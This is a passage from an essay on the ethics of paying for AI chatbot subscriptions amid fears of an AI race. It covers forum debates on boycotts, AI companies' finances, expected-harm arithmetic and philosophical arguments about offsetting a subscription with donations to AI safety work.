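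Free riding is hardly a problem for a data strike, because turning off training requires a minute of a user's time rather than $15 a month. A strike would fail mostly because people don't know about the setting or can't be bothered to change it.

### Boycotters as vigilantes

Some philosophers worry about the power that successful boycotts give consumers. The political philosopher Waheed Hussain asked in 2012 whether ethical consumerism is an impermissible form of vigilantism. A vigilante has no authority to punish people, even if they are guilty. Consumers who act together can force a company to change policies that affect many other people. Hussain argued that citizens in a democracy should settle such questions through procedures that give everyone a say. A boycott gives the most influence to those who spend the most, and boycotters may never consult the other people affected.

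Hussain thought boycotts were acceptable if consumers treated them as an early, informal part of making law. Roughly, consumers must respect people's basic liberties, appeal to the common good, deliberate in a reasonably representative way, and leave the final decision to the legislature. A boycott that demands a law on the training of dangerous models could meet these conditions. One that tried to stop the training outright might not, because a few million subscribers in rich countries would be deciding for billions of people, including patients who hope AI will find them a cure.

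Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald replied in 2018, defending what they were willing to call market vigilantism and arguing that Hussain's conditions are too strict. Shoppers who just want the cheapest shirt also influence how factories treat their workers, and nobody expects them to hold a representative discussion first. It would be strange if buying a different shirt became wrong only because the buyer was thinking about the workers. Governments also neglect some serious wrongs, especially when the victims live abroad and can't vote, so consumers who waited for a law might never get one.

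The reply is convincing about individual purchases, since nobody needs a mandate to stop paying for something they think is wrong. It is less convincing about an organised campaign, because organisation turns millions of harmless choices into power over others, which was Hussain's worry. With AI, however, the alternative to the boycotters' judgement is often that of a few executives, whom the public didn't elect either. If a legislature has debated the race and set limits, a boycott that tries to impose different ones needs more justification than it would if no legislature had acted.

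## The first users to ask whether they should pay, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023, OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month, a price that has not changed since, according to TechRadar's *People are starting to think ChatGPT is too cheap*. A month later it gave subscribers GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. People soon began asking online whether it was wrong to pay. Most of the debate took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members discuss how to do the most good with their time and money.

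Many of these people already believed that AI might kill everyone. They mostly assumed the race was dangerous and argued about whether paying $20 a month made it worse. There were too few of them to noticeably reduce OpenAI's revenue, even if they had all refused to pay.

### Reasons for and against paying

An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed three reasons for a boycott and three against, without taking a side. The reasons in favour were:

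- Subscribers pay one of the leading companies to improve a technology that may destroy humanity.
- People who warn about AI are more believable if they give something up for it. A friend who hears that they haven't signed up for ChatGPT will ask why.
- Other movements set an example. Animal rights activists are usually vegetarian or vegan, and some climate activists don't fly.

The reasons against were:

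- Safety research and lobbying matter far more than personal purchases, and a boycott might distract from them.
- People who avoid AI will understand it less well.
- Someone who earns more by using ChatGPT can give the extra money to AI safety organisations.

Of the three reasons in favour, only the first depends on what the $20 does, since the other two depend on other people noticing the refusal. In 2024, a vegan on LessWrong wrote that a subscription, unlike a meal, is a private purchase, and doubted that even seven years of veganism had influenced anyone.

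In response to the list, one commenter said a boycott would make more sense if there were a movement of AI safety activists to run it. Another doubted that such a movement would know what to ask for, since even experts on AI policy weren't sure where to direct their efforts.

*Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* was posted on LessWrong by a user who worried about being "a raindrop in a dangerous flood" but wanted the model for work, and perhaps for a later career in AI safety. Most replies called the effect of one subscription negligible. One commenter refuses to eat meat on principle, whether or not it changes the supply chain, but did not apply the same principle to AI. They argued that a moral stance is worth nothing if everyone dies, so only the effect on the risk should count. The commenter thought the threat of extinction made avoiding complicity irrelevant, whereas one might expect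 it to matter more when the wrong is graver.

### The restaurant

Another LessWrong user agreed that using a chatbot would do almost no harm but still felt disdain for chatbots. The user compared this to how you would feel if a man killed your family, got away with it, and now ran the best restaurant in town. Eating there would have no bad consequences, but you probably wouldn't even consider it.

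One reply was that the analogy fails because OpenAI developed ChatGPT recklessly but without malice. The user answered that most people would also avoid the restaurant if its owner had killed their family through recklessness. That seems right. A drunk driver who kills a child is less wicked than a murderer, but we still wouldn't expect the child's parents to buy from his business.

But other differences matter more. The owner's crime is over, and the customer is one of his victims. Her refusal expresses loyalty to the dead, and a stranger to the town would have much less reason to stay away. AI users have not lost their families to the race, and the harm its critics fear is still to come. A closer analogy would be an owner who drives home drunk every night and spends part of his takings on faster cars. Most people would avoid that restaurant too, but mainly because their money would make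 the roads more dangerous. The original analogy was supposed to show that a purchase can be wrong without bad effects, but in this closer version the main objection to the purchase is its effects.

A third participant did refuse to use chatbots, and compared the decision to a vegan's. This person answered the objection that one more subscriber makes little difference by saying that one subscription is all the leverage a consumer has. That is true, but most consumers are also voters, and some may be donors or engineers.

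### Whether the companies needed the money

The most important disagreement was about money. In the restaurant discussion, one commenter said paying for ChatGPT would be bad if it increased the resources that go into making AI dangerous, but argued that it didn't. According to the commenter, if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell that much stock. A $20 subscription would make the stock slightly more valuable, so existing shareholders would give up a slightly smaller part of the company. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a customer who spends a great deal or a boycott large enough for the company to notice.

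On the other side, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2024 that investors put up money because they expect customers to pay eventually. If everyone used the free version and nobody would pay for a better one, investors would lose interest. On this view, the $20 matters less as revenue than as evidence that the product can earn money.

Both sides can accept the earlier estimate that a $240 subscription also brings OpenAI about $96 of new capital. They disagree about where the combined $336 goes. If OpenAI has already decided how much to spend, its shareholders keep $336 worth of stock they would otherwise have given up, and the race doesn't speed up. If OpenAI spends whatever it can get, it spends $336 more.

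Until early 2026, events seemed to favour the first view. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), so customers covered less than two fifths of the spending. OpenAI had no trouble raising the rest, and raised another $122 billion early in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. But investors may have invested so much because revenue had more than tripled in a year, so easy fundraising doesn't show that subscriptions are irrelevant to it.

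The autumn of 2026 was a better test because investors had become reluctant. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that they were starting to doubt that spending on data centres would earn quick returns. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. If a lower valuation only diluted shareholders, OpenAI would still have raised $30 billion, giving up 2.4 percent of the company instead of 2.1 percent. Instead it asked for less money and offered only 1.6 percent. Investors' doubts reduced the sum it tried to raise, as the second view predicts.

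Yet OpenAI did not cut its spending. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, according to unverified press reports that Dina (2026) summarises in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It could afford this because it still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). So OpenAI had trouble raising money in late 2026 but was not yet short of it.

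OpenAI may soon face a funding constraint. It forecasts 2027 revenue of $105 billion, three times the 2026 figure, and cash burn of $40 billion, which implies spending of about $145 billion. If it spent that much while revenue stayed at $35 billion, it would burn $110 billion and exhaust its reserves within the year. It would then have to spend less or raise far more than the $20 billion it was struggling to find. Under this plan, customers supply nearly three quarters of the money, so their payments matter directly as well as serving as evidence for investors.

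Anthropic needed investors' money even less. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, as Mowshowitz notes, so it had used only about $10 billion. Customers had paid for more of its work than investors had, spending $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. With so much cash unspent, one more subscription would hardly have changed what Anthropic did that year. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, six times its cash, and will need customers to pay for most of it.

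People who called a $20 subscription harmless in 2023 were roughly right about the short run, because OpenAI's plans did not depend on subscribers' money and a single subscription gave investors almost no information. But they were wrong to assume this would always be true of AI companies.

One LessWrong commenter went further and suggested that subscriptions might slow the race, because if GPT-4 earned billions, executives might ask why they should risk a disaster to train GPT-5. The commenter admitted that this was far-fetched, and it now looks wrong. OpenAI's revenue grew more than ninefold between 2024 and 2026, and the company burned more than five times as much cash in 2026 as in 2025.

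### The cancellations of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, which ended the team, as Salib (2024) recounts in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever did not join in the criticism and said he was confident that OpenAI would build an AI "that is both safe and beneficial", Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, later told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term AI safety remained.

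The public also learned that departing employees could lose their shares in the company unless they promised never to criticise it. Several people on the two forums then cancelled their subscriptions. One had thought that paying $20 a month was probably fine because better-informed people with the same worries still worked at OpenAI. The subscriber lost that reassurance when those people left and spoke out about their worries.

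This was a sensible way for an outsider to judge a secretive company, but it could only show whether OpenAI was careful, not whether it needed the $20. Anyone who had paid because the money made no difference had the same reason to pay in June as in April. Those who cancelled must have thought that the money mattered a little, or that supporting a reckless company is wrong even if the money makes no difference.

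That May, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and to stop using the free version too, because their conversations might be worth more to OpenAI than the subscription fee. Its author had switched to Claude.

In June the blogger Peter McCluskey announced that he had cancelled his subscription over the threats to employees' shares and what he called a pattern of lying by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He hoped to discourage good researchers from joining OpenAI until it reformed, for instance by firing Altman. He thought a few such refusals could decide whether the company led the field in five years or was a distant third. He did not expect a boycott to get enough attention to influence OpenAI.

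McCluskey was right to expect little from lost revenue. If 10,000 subscribers had left for a year, OpenAI would have lost $2.4 million, less than 0.1% of its 2024 revenue. A gifted researcher is much harder to replace than $2.4 million. But McCluskey had to persuade researchers with his published reasons, and cancelling made those reasons more credible only if he gave something up. Several commenters said they had given up little by moving to Claude, which they found as good or better. His plan could also backfire, because the researchers most likely to listen are those who care most about safety, and OpenAI would be left with those who care less.

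It is hard to say whether he deterred anyone. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026, but PYMNTS attributes this partly to Anthropic's popular coding tool.

Some of McCluskey's readers thought he was hurting himself more than OpenAI. One recommended writing to politicians in favour of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. Another wanted a boycott of perhaps a month, with a well-known leader and a list of specific complaints, because the publicity would be worth far more than the withheld money.

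*OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, a later post on LessWrong, tried to turn these ideas into a petition. Signers would stop paying until OpenAI made changes that each of them had chosen. The main demands would come from the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise safety concerns without retaliation. The post argued that subscribers had leverage because, by one estimate, individuals on the $20 plan brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Business customers overtook them in 2026.

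Letting signers choose from several demands would attract people with different worries but weaken the threat. If half the signers would come back for one concession and half for another, OpenAI could win back one half and ignore the other. The post's author expected objections that the campaign would fail without a famous advocate or a large marketing budget, and replied that even a modest boycott among people in the technology industry might persuade some engineers not to work for OpenAI, which McCluskey also hoped for.

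### Multiplying a tiny chance by everyone

The May 2024 post also argued that paying OpenAI might be "by far the most horrific act" that many people regularly commit. According to the post, one subscription has only a minute chance of contributing to human extinction, but extinction would be so terrible that the expected harm could still be vast.

The commenter who refuses meat had considered a similar idea in 2023, that an extra $60 might push OpenAI's quarterly revenue past a round number and inspire someone there to work a little harder. If OpenAI rounds the figure to the nearest $10 million, the chance of passing one is about 1 in 170,000. No one knows how likely the extra effort is to end the world. The commenter suggested an overall risk of 1 in 10 billion that the $60 would do so, and proposed multiplying it by everyone who might ever live. That gives 0.8 expected deaths if only the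 8 billion people alive today are counted, and a million if there are ten million billion future people.

A less arbitrary estimate can start from the assumption, used earlier for the consultant, that a year of OpenAI's work adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. If the danger is proportional to revenue, a year's subscription at $240 adds 5 in a trillion to that chance, or 0.04 expected deaths among people now alive. If each victim would lose 40 years, the expected loss is about 1.6 years of life. Broome estimated that one person's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions cause the loss of little more than six months.

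So people who accept these assumptions don't need to count future generations to conclude that subscribing is seriously wrong. But the result depends on the assumptions. If a year of OpenAI's work adds only one in a billion to the chance of extinction, the expected loss from a subscription is about 50 seconds of life. If OpenAI already has all the money it can use, the expected loss is almost zero. Multiplying by ten million billion future people makes all these results look enormous, which hides how much they differ.

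The same multiplication inflates benefits. Suppose that 5,000 people work on AI safety, that together they lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point a year, and that ChatGPT makes one of them 5 percent more productive. Her subscription then lowers the chance by 1 in 100 million, which is 2,000 times as much as it raises it. Among people now alive, she saves 80 lives and costs 0.04. If future people count too, she saves 100 million lives and costs 50,000. The comparison comes out the same either way, as a formula shows:

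net lives saved = N × (q − p)

Here N is the number of lives at stake, p is the chance of extinction that the subscription adds, and q is the chance that it removes. A larger N increases the size of the answer but can't change its sign.

The same reasoning also inflates the stakes of acts other than using chatbots. If a letter to a legislator has a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it saves 10,000 future lives on average. Cooking dinner for a tired safety researcher might save thousands more. When every small act has consequences on this scale, calling one of them the most horrific requires comparing chances of around one in a trillion, which nobody can measure. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of vast outcomes decide everything.

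Defenders of the argument can reply that a subscriber's chance is small only because she is one of many. A hundred million subscribers together provide tens of billions of dollars, and her chance is a share of their effect, much like the risk from one part in a nuclear reactor. This answers the charge of fanaticism well and distinguishes the subscription from the dinner. But the same reply applies equally to the safety researcher, whose contribution is a share of her field's achievements.

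### Whether worried people should use the tools anyway

Many people on the forums thought those who worry about AI would do more good by using it. One said chatbots made them several percent more productive, and another said ChatGPT greatly helped their whole team. A LessWrong user who found AI tools repellent also argued that if worried people restrict themselves and everyone else does not, power will shift towards people who don't worry.

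This is a strong argument for people who do safety work, but most subscribers don't. In a comment of 17 March 2023 on *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a user called TheoC said that paying might be right for someone who used ChatGPT directly for research on making AI safe, but was probably very harmful for anyone else. In the formula, q is close to zero for a person who uses ChatGPT to write advertisements or plan holidays, unless they put the time or money they save toward safety.

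Even a safety researcher should count only what she gains over the next best tool. By mid-2024, OpenAI's latest model was available free, with usage limits. If paying made her just 0.1 percent more productive than using the free version, her subscription would still do 40 times as much good as harm under the earlier assumptions. If safety research were also only a hundredth as effective as assumed, the subscription would do more harm than good.

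The May 2024 post expressed distrust of such calculations even when they favoured paying. In the same way, an animal welfare campaigner could justify eating factory-farmed meat at the nearest restaurant because it saves time for helping animals. The post conceded that the sums might be right but said that a broader view of ethics would discourage such reasoning. There is also a practical reason for suspicion, since people who want the subscription are the ones deciding whether their work is important enough to justify it.

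Others looked for a compromise. In 2023 one LessWrong user planned to rely on openly available models and put off paying OpenAI for as long as possible. Suppose OpenAI needs four generations of products to become a great success, and each generation matters equally. Someone who pays only for the fourth withholds three quarters of her support, but gets nearly all the benefit because the last product is so much better than the first. If early sales do most to convince investors, she withholds even more. But a safety researcher who waits might go without the products in the years when her work matters most.

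Another commenter suggested buying access to the same models through OpenAI's service for programmers, which charges by the amount of text. A typical user would pay OpenAI far less than $20 a month this way and keep most of the product's benefits, but in 2024 some features, such as custom versions of ChatGPT, came only with the subscription.

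## Offsetting a subscription with donations, 2023 to 2025

On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jeffrey Ladish announced a different compromise on the Effective Altruism Forum. He planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over the next two years and donate another $480 to organisations trying to reduce the dangers of AI. This is moral offsetting, which means making up for one's contribution to a harm by paying for an equal reduction in it. Airline passengers do something similar when they pay to have as much carbon dioxide removed from the air as their flight adds. Whether offsetting a subscription works depends on how much harm the donation prevents compared with how much the subscription causes, and on whether doing good can make up for doing harm at all.

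### Ladish's $480

Half of Ladish's donation was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and half was for GovAI, a research centre that works on AI policy. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, he called OpenAI's behaviour reckless but advised people who worried about AI to keep paying for its products, whether or not they offset the cost, because he thought they would fall behind everyone else without them. His $20 a month was very little to a company that spent hundreds of millions on training, but he wanted to acknowledge that it was something.

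One of his reasons for donating was that people who contribute to a harm usually do nothing about it, often because they haven't noticed. Another was that a public donation shows others that the donor cares enough to pay, which may make it easier for them to act together. He knew the usual objection that someone who wants to do the most good should give to the most effective charity, not to whichever cause her own purchases damage. The objection matters less for a donor who already thinks AI safety is the best cause.

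Ladish chose the one-to-one ratio because it was a natural number for people to settle on, not because he had calculated it. He doubted that rough estimates of the harm would be very useful.

Some readers thought even this was too much effort. Peter Hartree suggested that if Ladish's time was worth $500 an hour, the decision might not have been worth the time he spent thinking about it. He added that if someone told him about such an offset, he would think they had lost focus on what mattered, so the donation may not send the signal Ladish intended. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that worrying about such small harms caused more stress than it was worth, and that Ladish's job did far more good than his subscription did harm. He suspected that many people who make these calculations mainly want to avoid causing harm themselves and find the figures afterwards. He may be right,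 but that isn't an objection to offsetting, because wanting not to harm people is a respectable motive and needs no calculation of the total good to justify it.

### Whether safety work needs people or money

TheoC, the user who had said that paying was probably very harmful for anyone outside safety research, raised a more serious objection. TheoC argued that safety research lacked ideas, talent and infrastructure more than money, so an extra dollar for OpenAI would speed up the race more than an extra dollar for a charity would help to make AI safe. Donating the same amount as the subscription would therefore not be enough to offset it.

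Another comment in the same discussion counts against part of this objection. Ladish had guessed that GovAI was not badly short of money, but Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied that it was "funding constrained". He said it had not yet secured enough money even to continue at its current size, and he expected the shortage to limit its hiring and growth over the next couple of years. MIRI's staff, by contrast, had told Ladish that they could use more money but were not badly short of it. Garfinkel was speaking for an organisation that wanted donations, but he was in a position to know its finances. On this evidence, Ladish's $240 to GovAI probably did more than his $240 to MIRI.

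The argument resumed in May 2024 in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, the post that asked readers to leave ChatGPT. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, already funded much safety work, so small donors would be funding projects it had passed over. Another doubted that donations could do so little when companies spent far more on making AI powerful than anyone spent on making it safe.

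The difference in total spending doesn't show what the next dollar would do. A field with little money may still have nobody to hire. But money can pay to train people, and a small donor can support work that a foundation has overlooked or may face limits on funding, such as lobbying. If the donor excuses her subscription because investors would have replaced her $240, she also has to consider whether a foundation would have replaced her donation.

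The same discussion produced a useful test. A user should cancel a subscription if it is worth less to her than its price plus the price of the offset. Suppose ChatGPT is worth $35 a month to her and costs $20. She should keep it if the offset costs $1 a month and cancel if it costs $17. Economists recommend pollution taxes for a similar reason. Polluters who must pay for the damage stop when the activity isn't worth that much to them. The test only works for someone who knows the price of the offset.

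### Dickens's model

In 2024, a commenter on *Boycott OpenAI*, McCluskey's announcement that he had cancelled his subscription, claimed that donating less than $1 to a fund supporting AI safety work would offset $20 paid to OpenAI, but explicitly offered no justification. Another commenter, on *Jacob Watts's quick takes*, thought donating $10 a year would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription.

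Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, tried to calculate it. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.) He reasoned that a dollar of revenue raises a company's valuation, which lets the company raise more capital and spend it. That extra spending is a tiny fraction of what all AI companies spend, so he assumed that it does the same fraction of their harm. A donor who pays that fraction of the cost of cancelling *all* the harm has offset her dollar:

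donation per dollar = (r × s × C) / S

Here r is the valuation added per dollar of revenue, s is the share of its valuation that the company raises and spends, C is the cost of cancelling all the companies' harm, and S is their total spending. One advantage of this method is that it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. If the danger doubles, so do both the harm done by the subscription and the good done by a donation that removes a given fraction of the danger.

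| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| r | about 7 | The typical start-up's valuation in 2025 as a multiple of its revenue. Anthropic's was 36, which Dickens put down to high hopes for future products |
| s | 5 to 20 percent | What AI companies had raised in the past, and what start-ups usually raise |
| C | $30 million to $100 million, multiplied by 10 to 100 | A guess at yearly spending on AI safety, and another at how many times as much would be enough |
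| S | $66 billion in 2026 | Funds raised in 2025 by OpenAI ($40 billion), Anthropic ($13 billion) and Elon Musk's xAI (perhaps $10 billion), assuming that they would last 18 months and that these companies did half of all AI spending |

The last figure should be $84 billion a year, not $66 billion. The three companies raised $63 billion, and doubling that gives $126 billion over 18 months. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about C. Dickens said he had no clue what cancelling the harm would cost. He suspected that even a hundred times as much technical research would not be enough, but thought the money might suffice if some of it went to policy work or led companies to do more safety research themselves. He also admitted that money alone could not make AI safe, although the model is based on the assumption that it can.

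The calculation is easy to do by hand. The middle of a range such as 5 to 20 percent is best taken as 10 percent, which is twice the lower figure and half the upper one. By the same method, yearly safety spending is about $55 million and the multiplier about 32, so C is about $1.7 billion. The result is:

7 × 0.10 × $1.7 billion / $66 billion ≈ $0.018

A subscriber would therefore owe a little under two cents per dollar, or about $4.40 a year on a $240 subscription. Dickens's own model, which used ranges throughout, gave a median of six cents and a mean of 87 cents. At the mean, offsetting a $20 monthly subscription would take a donation of about $17 a month.

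The median is the middle value, with half the possibilities above it, while the mean also depends on how far above it they are. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 95 percent chance that she owes six cents per dollar and a 5 percent chance that she owes $16. The median is six cents, but the mean is about 86 cents, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Multiplying several uncertain numbers often gives a lopsided result like this, because they may all turn out to be high.

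Yet the ranges in Dickens's post are too narrow to explain why the mean donation is 87 cents when the median is six cents. Even with the highest figures he mentions (a valuation multiple of 36, a 20 percent share and a cost of $10 billion), the donation is only $1.09. A mean so far above the median must depend on values well beyond those. The most likely source is r, because Dickens saw a case that revenue raises a valuation "hardly at all" and a case that it raises it "a lot", and his post gives no limits for r.

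The post also doesn't explain why the median is six cents instead of two. The formula would give six if the central value were $5.7 billion for C, or 23 for r. As Dickens describes it, the calculation includes only the 70 cents of new capital that a dollar of revenue attracts, though the company can also spend the subscriber's dollar. Counting both would remove part of the difference by raising the hand calculation to 4.5 cents.

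Dickens took the mean as his answer, since offsetting is about expected effects. That is right for uncertainty about r, because a subscription does more harm if r is high, but it may be wrong for uncertainty about C. Suppose cancelling all the harm is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $100 billion. The mean cost is about $50 billion, but a donated dollar removes a hundred times as much danger if the lower figure is right, so its expected effect is the same as if the cost were known to be about $2 billion. A donor who used the mean cost would therefore give about 25 times as much as she needed to. But the danger is plausibly greater when safety is expensive, since a problem that is hard to solve is more likely to end in disaster. If the danger rises in proportion to the cost, the mean is the right figure.

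### The same calculation with the figures of 2026

The valuation cancels out of the formula, because multiplying valuation per dollar of revenue by the share of the valuation that a company raises gives the capital raised per dollar of revenue. The earlier estimate for OpenAI, $96 of new capital on a $240 subscription, comes to 40 cents per dollar. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, when its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so it raised about $1.20 per dollar of annual revenue.

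Total AI spending had grown far beyond Dickens's estimate. OpenAI's expected revenue and cash burn for 2026 imply spending of about $80 billion. Anthropic was on course for about $50 billion of revenue and had used little of its investors' money, so it probably spent about as much as it earned. If these two companies accounted for half of all AI spending, the total was about $260 billion.

| | Dickens's central values | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
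|---|---|---|---|
| New capital per dollar of revenue | $0.70 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| All companies' spending in a year | $66 billion | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| Donation per dollar if C is $0.3 billion | 0.3 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Donation per dollar if C is $1.7 billion | 1.8 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Donation per dollar if C is $10 billion | 11 cents | 1.5 cents | 4.6 cents |

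The 2026 figures lower the estimated cost of the offset, but part of that drop is misleading, because cancelling the harm companies do probably costs more if they spend four times as much. If C grows in proportion to their spending, the central estimate for OpenAI is about one cent per dollar, not far below Dickens's central value. The figure for Anthropic is probably too high, because the model counts only money that a company both raises and spends, and Anthropic had barely begun to spend what it raised.

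The size of the donation depends most on C, the cost of cancelling the harm. Moving from the bottom of Dickens's range for C to the top, $10 billion, multiplies the donation by 33, while changing the company from OpenAI to Anthropic multiplies it by three. C could also be higher than $10 billion. If no amount of money could make AI safe, both C and the donation owed would be infinite.

The commenter who suggested $10 a year also proposed a simpler method, which assumes that a 1 percent increase in safety spending cancels a 1 percent increase in spending on more powerful AI. If the world spends $55 million on safety and $66 billion on AI, a $240 subscription needs an offset of only 20 cents a year, a fiftieth of the $10. But this method implies that the current amount of safety work, doubled whenever the companies double their spending, would cancel everything the companies do, and anyone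 who accepts that has little reason to worry about the race.

The discussion with Watts also produced two ways to avoid the calculation. Watts wanted to subscribe to an open model run by a safety organisation, so that his money would pay for safety research. The other commenter suggested a checkbox that would let subscribers reserve all their payments for safety research. A company that already planned to spend more on such research than those subscribers paid could offer this without changing its spending. Watts's plan avoids that problem, but the organisation would have to compete with companies that run far better models.

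### Whether a donation removes the risk

Even a full offset may not make the subscription permissible. Barry and Cullity (2021) argued that when someone imposes a risk and reduces it by the same amount, whether she has acted permissibly overall depends on how she reduces it. They restated this argument in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, with an example about boats.

People in a town upstream go boating on a river, and their motors release a toxin that may harm people downstream. Meg takes out her motor boat but runs a machine that removes as much toxin as her boat adds. Peg rows. Both may affect who falls ill, since even Peg's oars stir the toxin, but neither makes anyone *more likely* to fall ill. Similarly, shaking a bag before someone draws lots will probably change who loses, but it doesn't change anyone's chance of losing. Greg, however, runs his motor boat on this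 river and his machine on another. He puts the people downstream of his boat in more danger, and they gain nothing from the cleaner water elsewhere.

The example answers an objection from the philosopher Orri Stefansson, who argued that people who emit greenhouse gases and offset them still harm some people while helping others. Barry and Cullity replied that when people emit, nobody can tell who will suffer from the emissions and who will benefit from the offset. In their view, nobody's chances get worse if the offset is large enough and comes at the right time.

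Offsetting the risk of human extinction passes this test more easily than offsetting emissions. Extinction would kill everyone, so a donation that makes it less likely protects the same people whom the subscription endangers. Other harms of the race are more like the one in Greg's case. A donation to MIRI doesn't help a translator who loses her livelihood to AI, nor does it help a company that a rogue model breaks into, unless it also happens to make such break-ins less likely.

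Delay is a bigger problem for offsetting AI risk than for offsetting carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a thousand years or more, so an offset that works a year late still removes almost all of the expected harm. Barry and Cullity estimate that a person who always offset their emissions a year late would shorten other people's lives by about four hours in total over a lifetime, compared with Broome's estimate of six months for a person who never offset. If the danger from AI is spread evenly over the next ten years and a donation takes two years to have any effect, a fifth of the added risk remains. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) argues that delay can increase the risk from emissions, and that people may have reason to avoid emitting even if they plan to offset.

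The kind of donation may also matter. Barry and Cullity accept offsets that take greenhouse gas out of the air but not those that pay other people to emit less. If Meg paid a neighbour to stay at home and then went boating herself, the water would be no dirtier than if he had gone instead. But the people downstream could object that neither should have polluted it. Policy work such as GovAI's mostly aims to make companies act more cautiously, so it resembles paying the neighbour. Technical safety research is a little more like Meg's machine, though it removes danger only if companies use it.

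On this view, Ladish's gift to GovAI was the wrong kind of offset, even though GovAI needed the money more. That is hard to accept. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters morally as much as Barry and Cullity claim. For those in danger, it matters whether a donation makes a disaster less likely, not how. Berkey's doubts seem justified, at least where the donor and the company her donation restrains would both have added to the same risk.

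Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, denies that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and also denies that only the net result matters. The second point applies to AI even if a donation cancels the whole risk. Barry and Cullity concede that Meg may do something wrong by joining the boaters who pollute the river. If paying for ChatGPT is wrong because it means taking part in the race, as some theories of complicity hold, someone who pays and then donates has still taken part.

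### Eating meat and paying an animal charity

Some critics compare offsetting a subscription with eating meat and donating to an animal charity. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster imagines a vegetarian called Jeff who works out that a $200 donation would prevent as much harm to animals as a year of eating meat would cause. He would rather pay than stay vegetarian, so he starts eating meat and gives $200 more than before.

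Jeff is in Greg's position, because the animals he eats are not the ones he helps. A commenter in the 2024 discussion thought this made offsetting more suitable for AI than for meat. Someone may object to killing animals or eating their flesh whatever the total effect, whereas the objection to a subscription is that it adds to a risk, and a donation can reverse that. This argument is convincing for people who object only to the risk. A vegetarian who rejects Jeff's bargain can consistently accept Ladish's, though a commenter who promoted offsetting for both had little need to worry about the difference.

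*Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), a blog post, separates the two practices in a similar way. In Foerster's strict sense, moral offsetting happens only when the bad act remains harmful despite the good one. A parent who leaves her child at football practice and collects him afterwards hasn't offset a wrong, because leaving him did no harm once she came back. A subscriber would be like this parent if her donation removed the added risk for everyone, but she is like Jeff if it only does an equal amount of good elsewhere.

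For people in Jeff's position, Foerster distinguishes between making a wrong act permissible and making up for the blame. Moral theories disagree about the first:

- A consequentialist who demands the best available set of acts will reject the bargain, because Jeff could give up meat *and* donate. One who compares each act with what would otherwise happen may accept it, provided that Jeff would not have made the donation as a vegetarian.
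- A theory that asks only whether a person does enough good over a lifetime can also accept it.
- A Kantian will usually reject it, since treating one person well doesn't make it permissible to use another merely as a means. But it isn't clear that a chatbot subscriber uses anyone in that way.
- A rule consequentialist, who favours the rules with the best results, may accept offsetting if people would follow an easier rule more often than a strict one.

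Under the second kind of consequentialism, a generous woman who would have given $240 to GovAI anyway can't count it against her AI subscription, while a man who gives the same amount only to ease his conscience can. This result is odd, but less so when offsetting is treated as accounting. Someone who has promised a tenth of her income to charity and now labels $240 of it an offset has given nothing extra, so the label does no additional good.

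Foerster thinks a donor does little to make up for her blame if she cares only about keeping her own record clean, but more if she wants not to leave the world worse off. In his view, a great sacrifice, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, may earn enough credit even with mixed motives. Ladish's stated reasons were mostly of the better kind, since he wanted to recognise harms and help people act together, but $240 a year is a much smaller sacrifice than a kidney.

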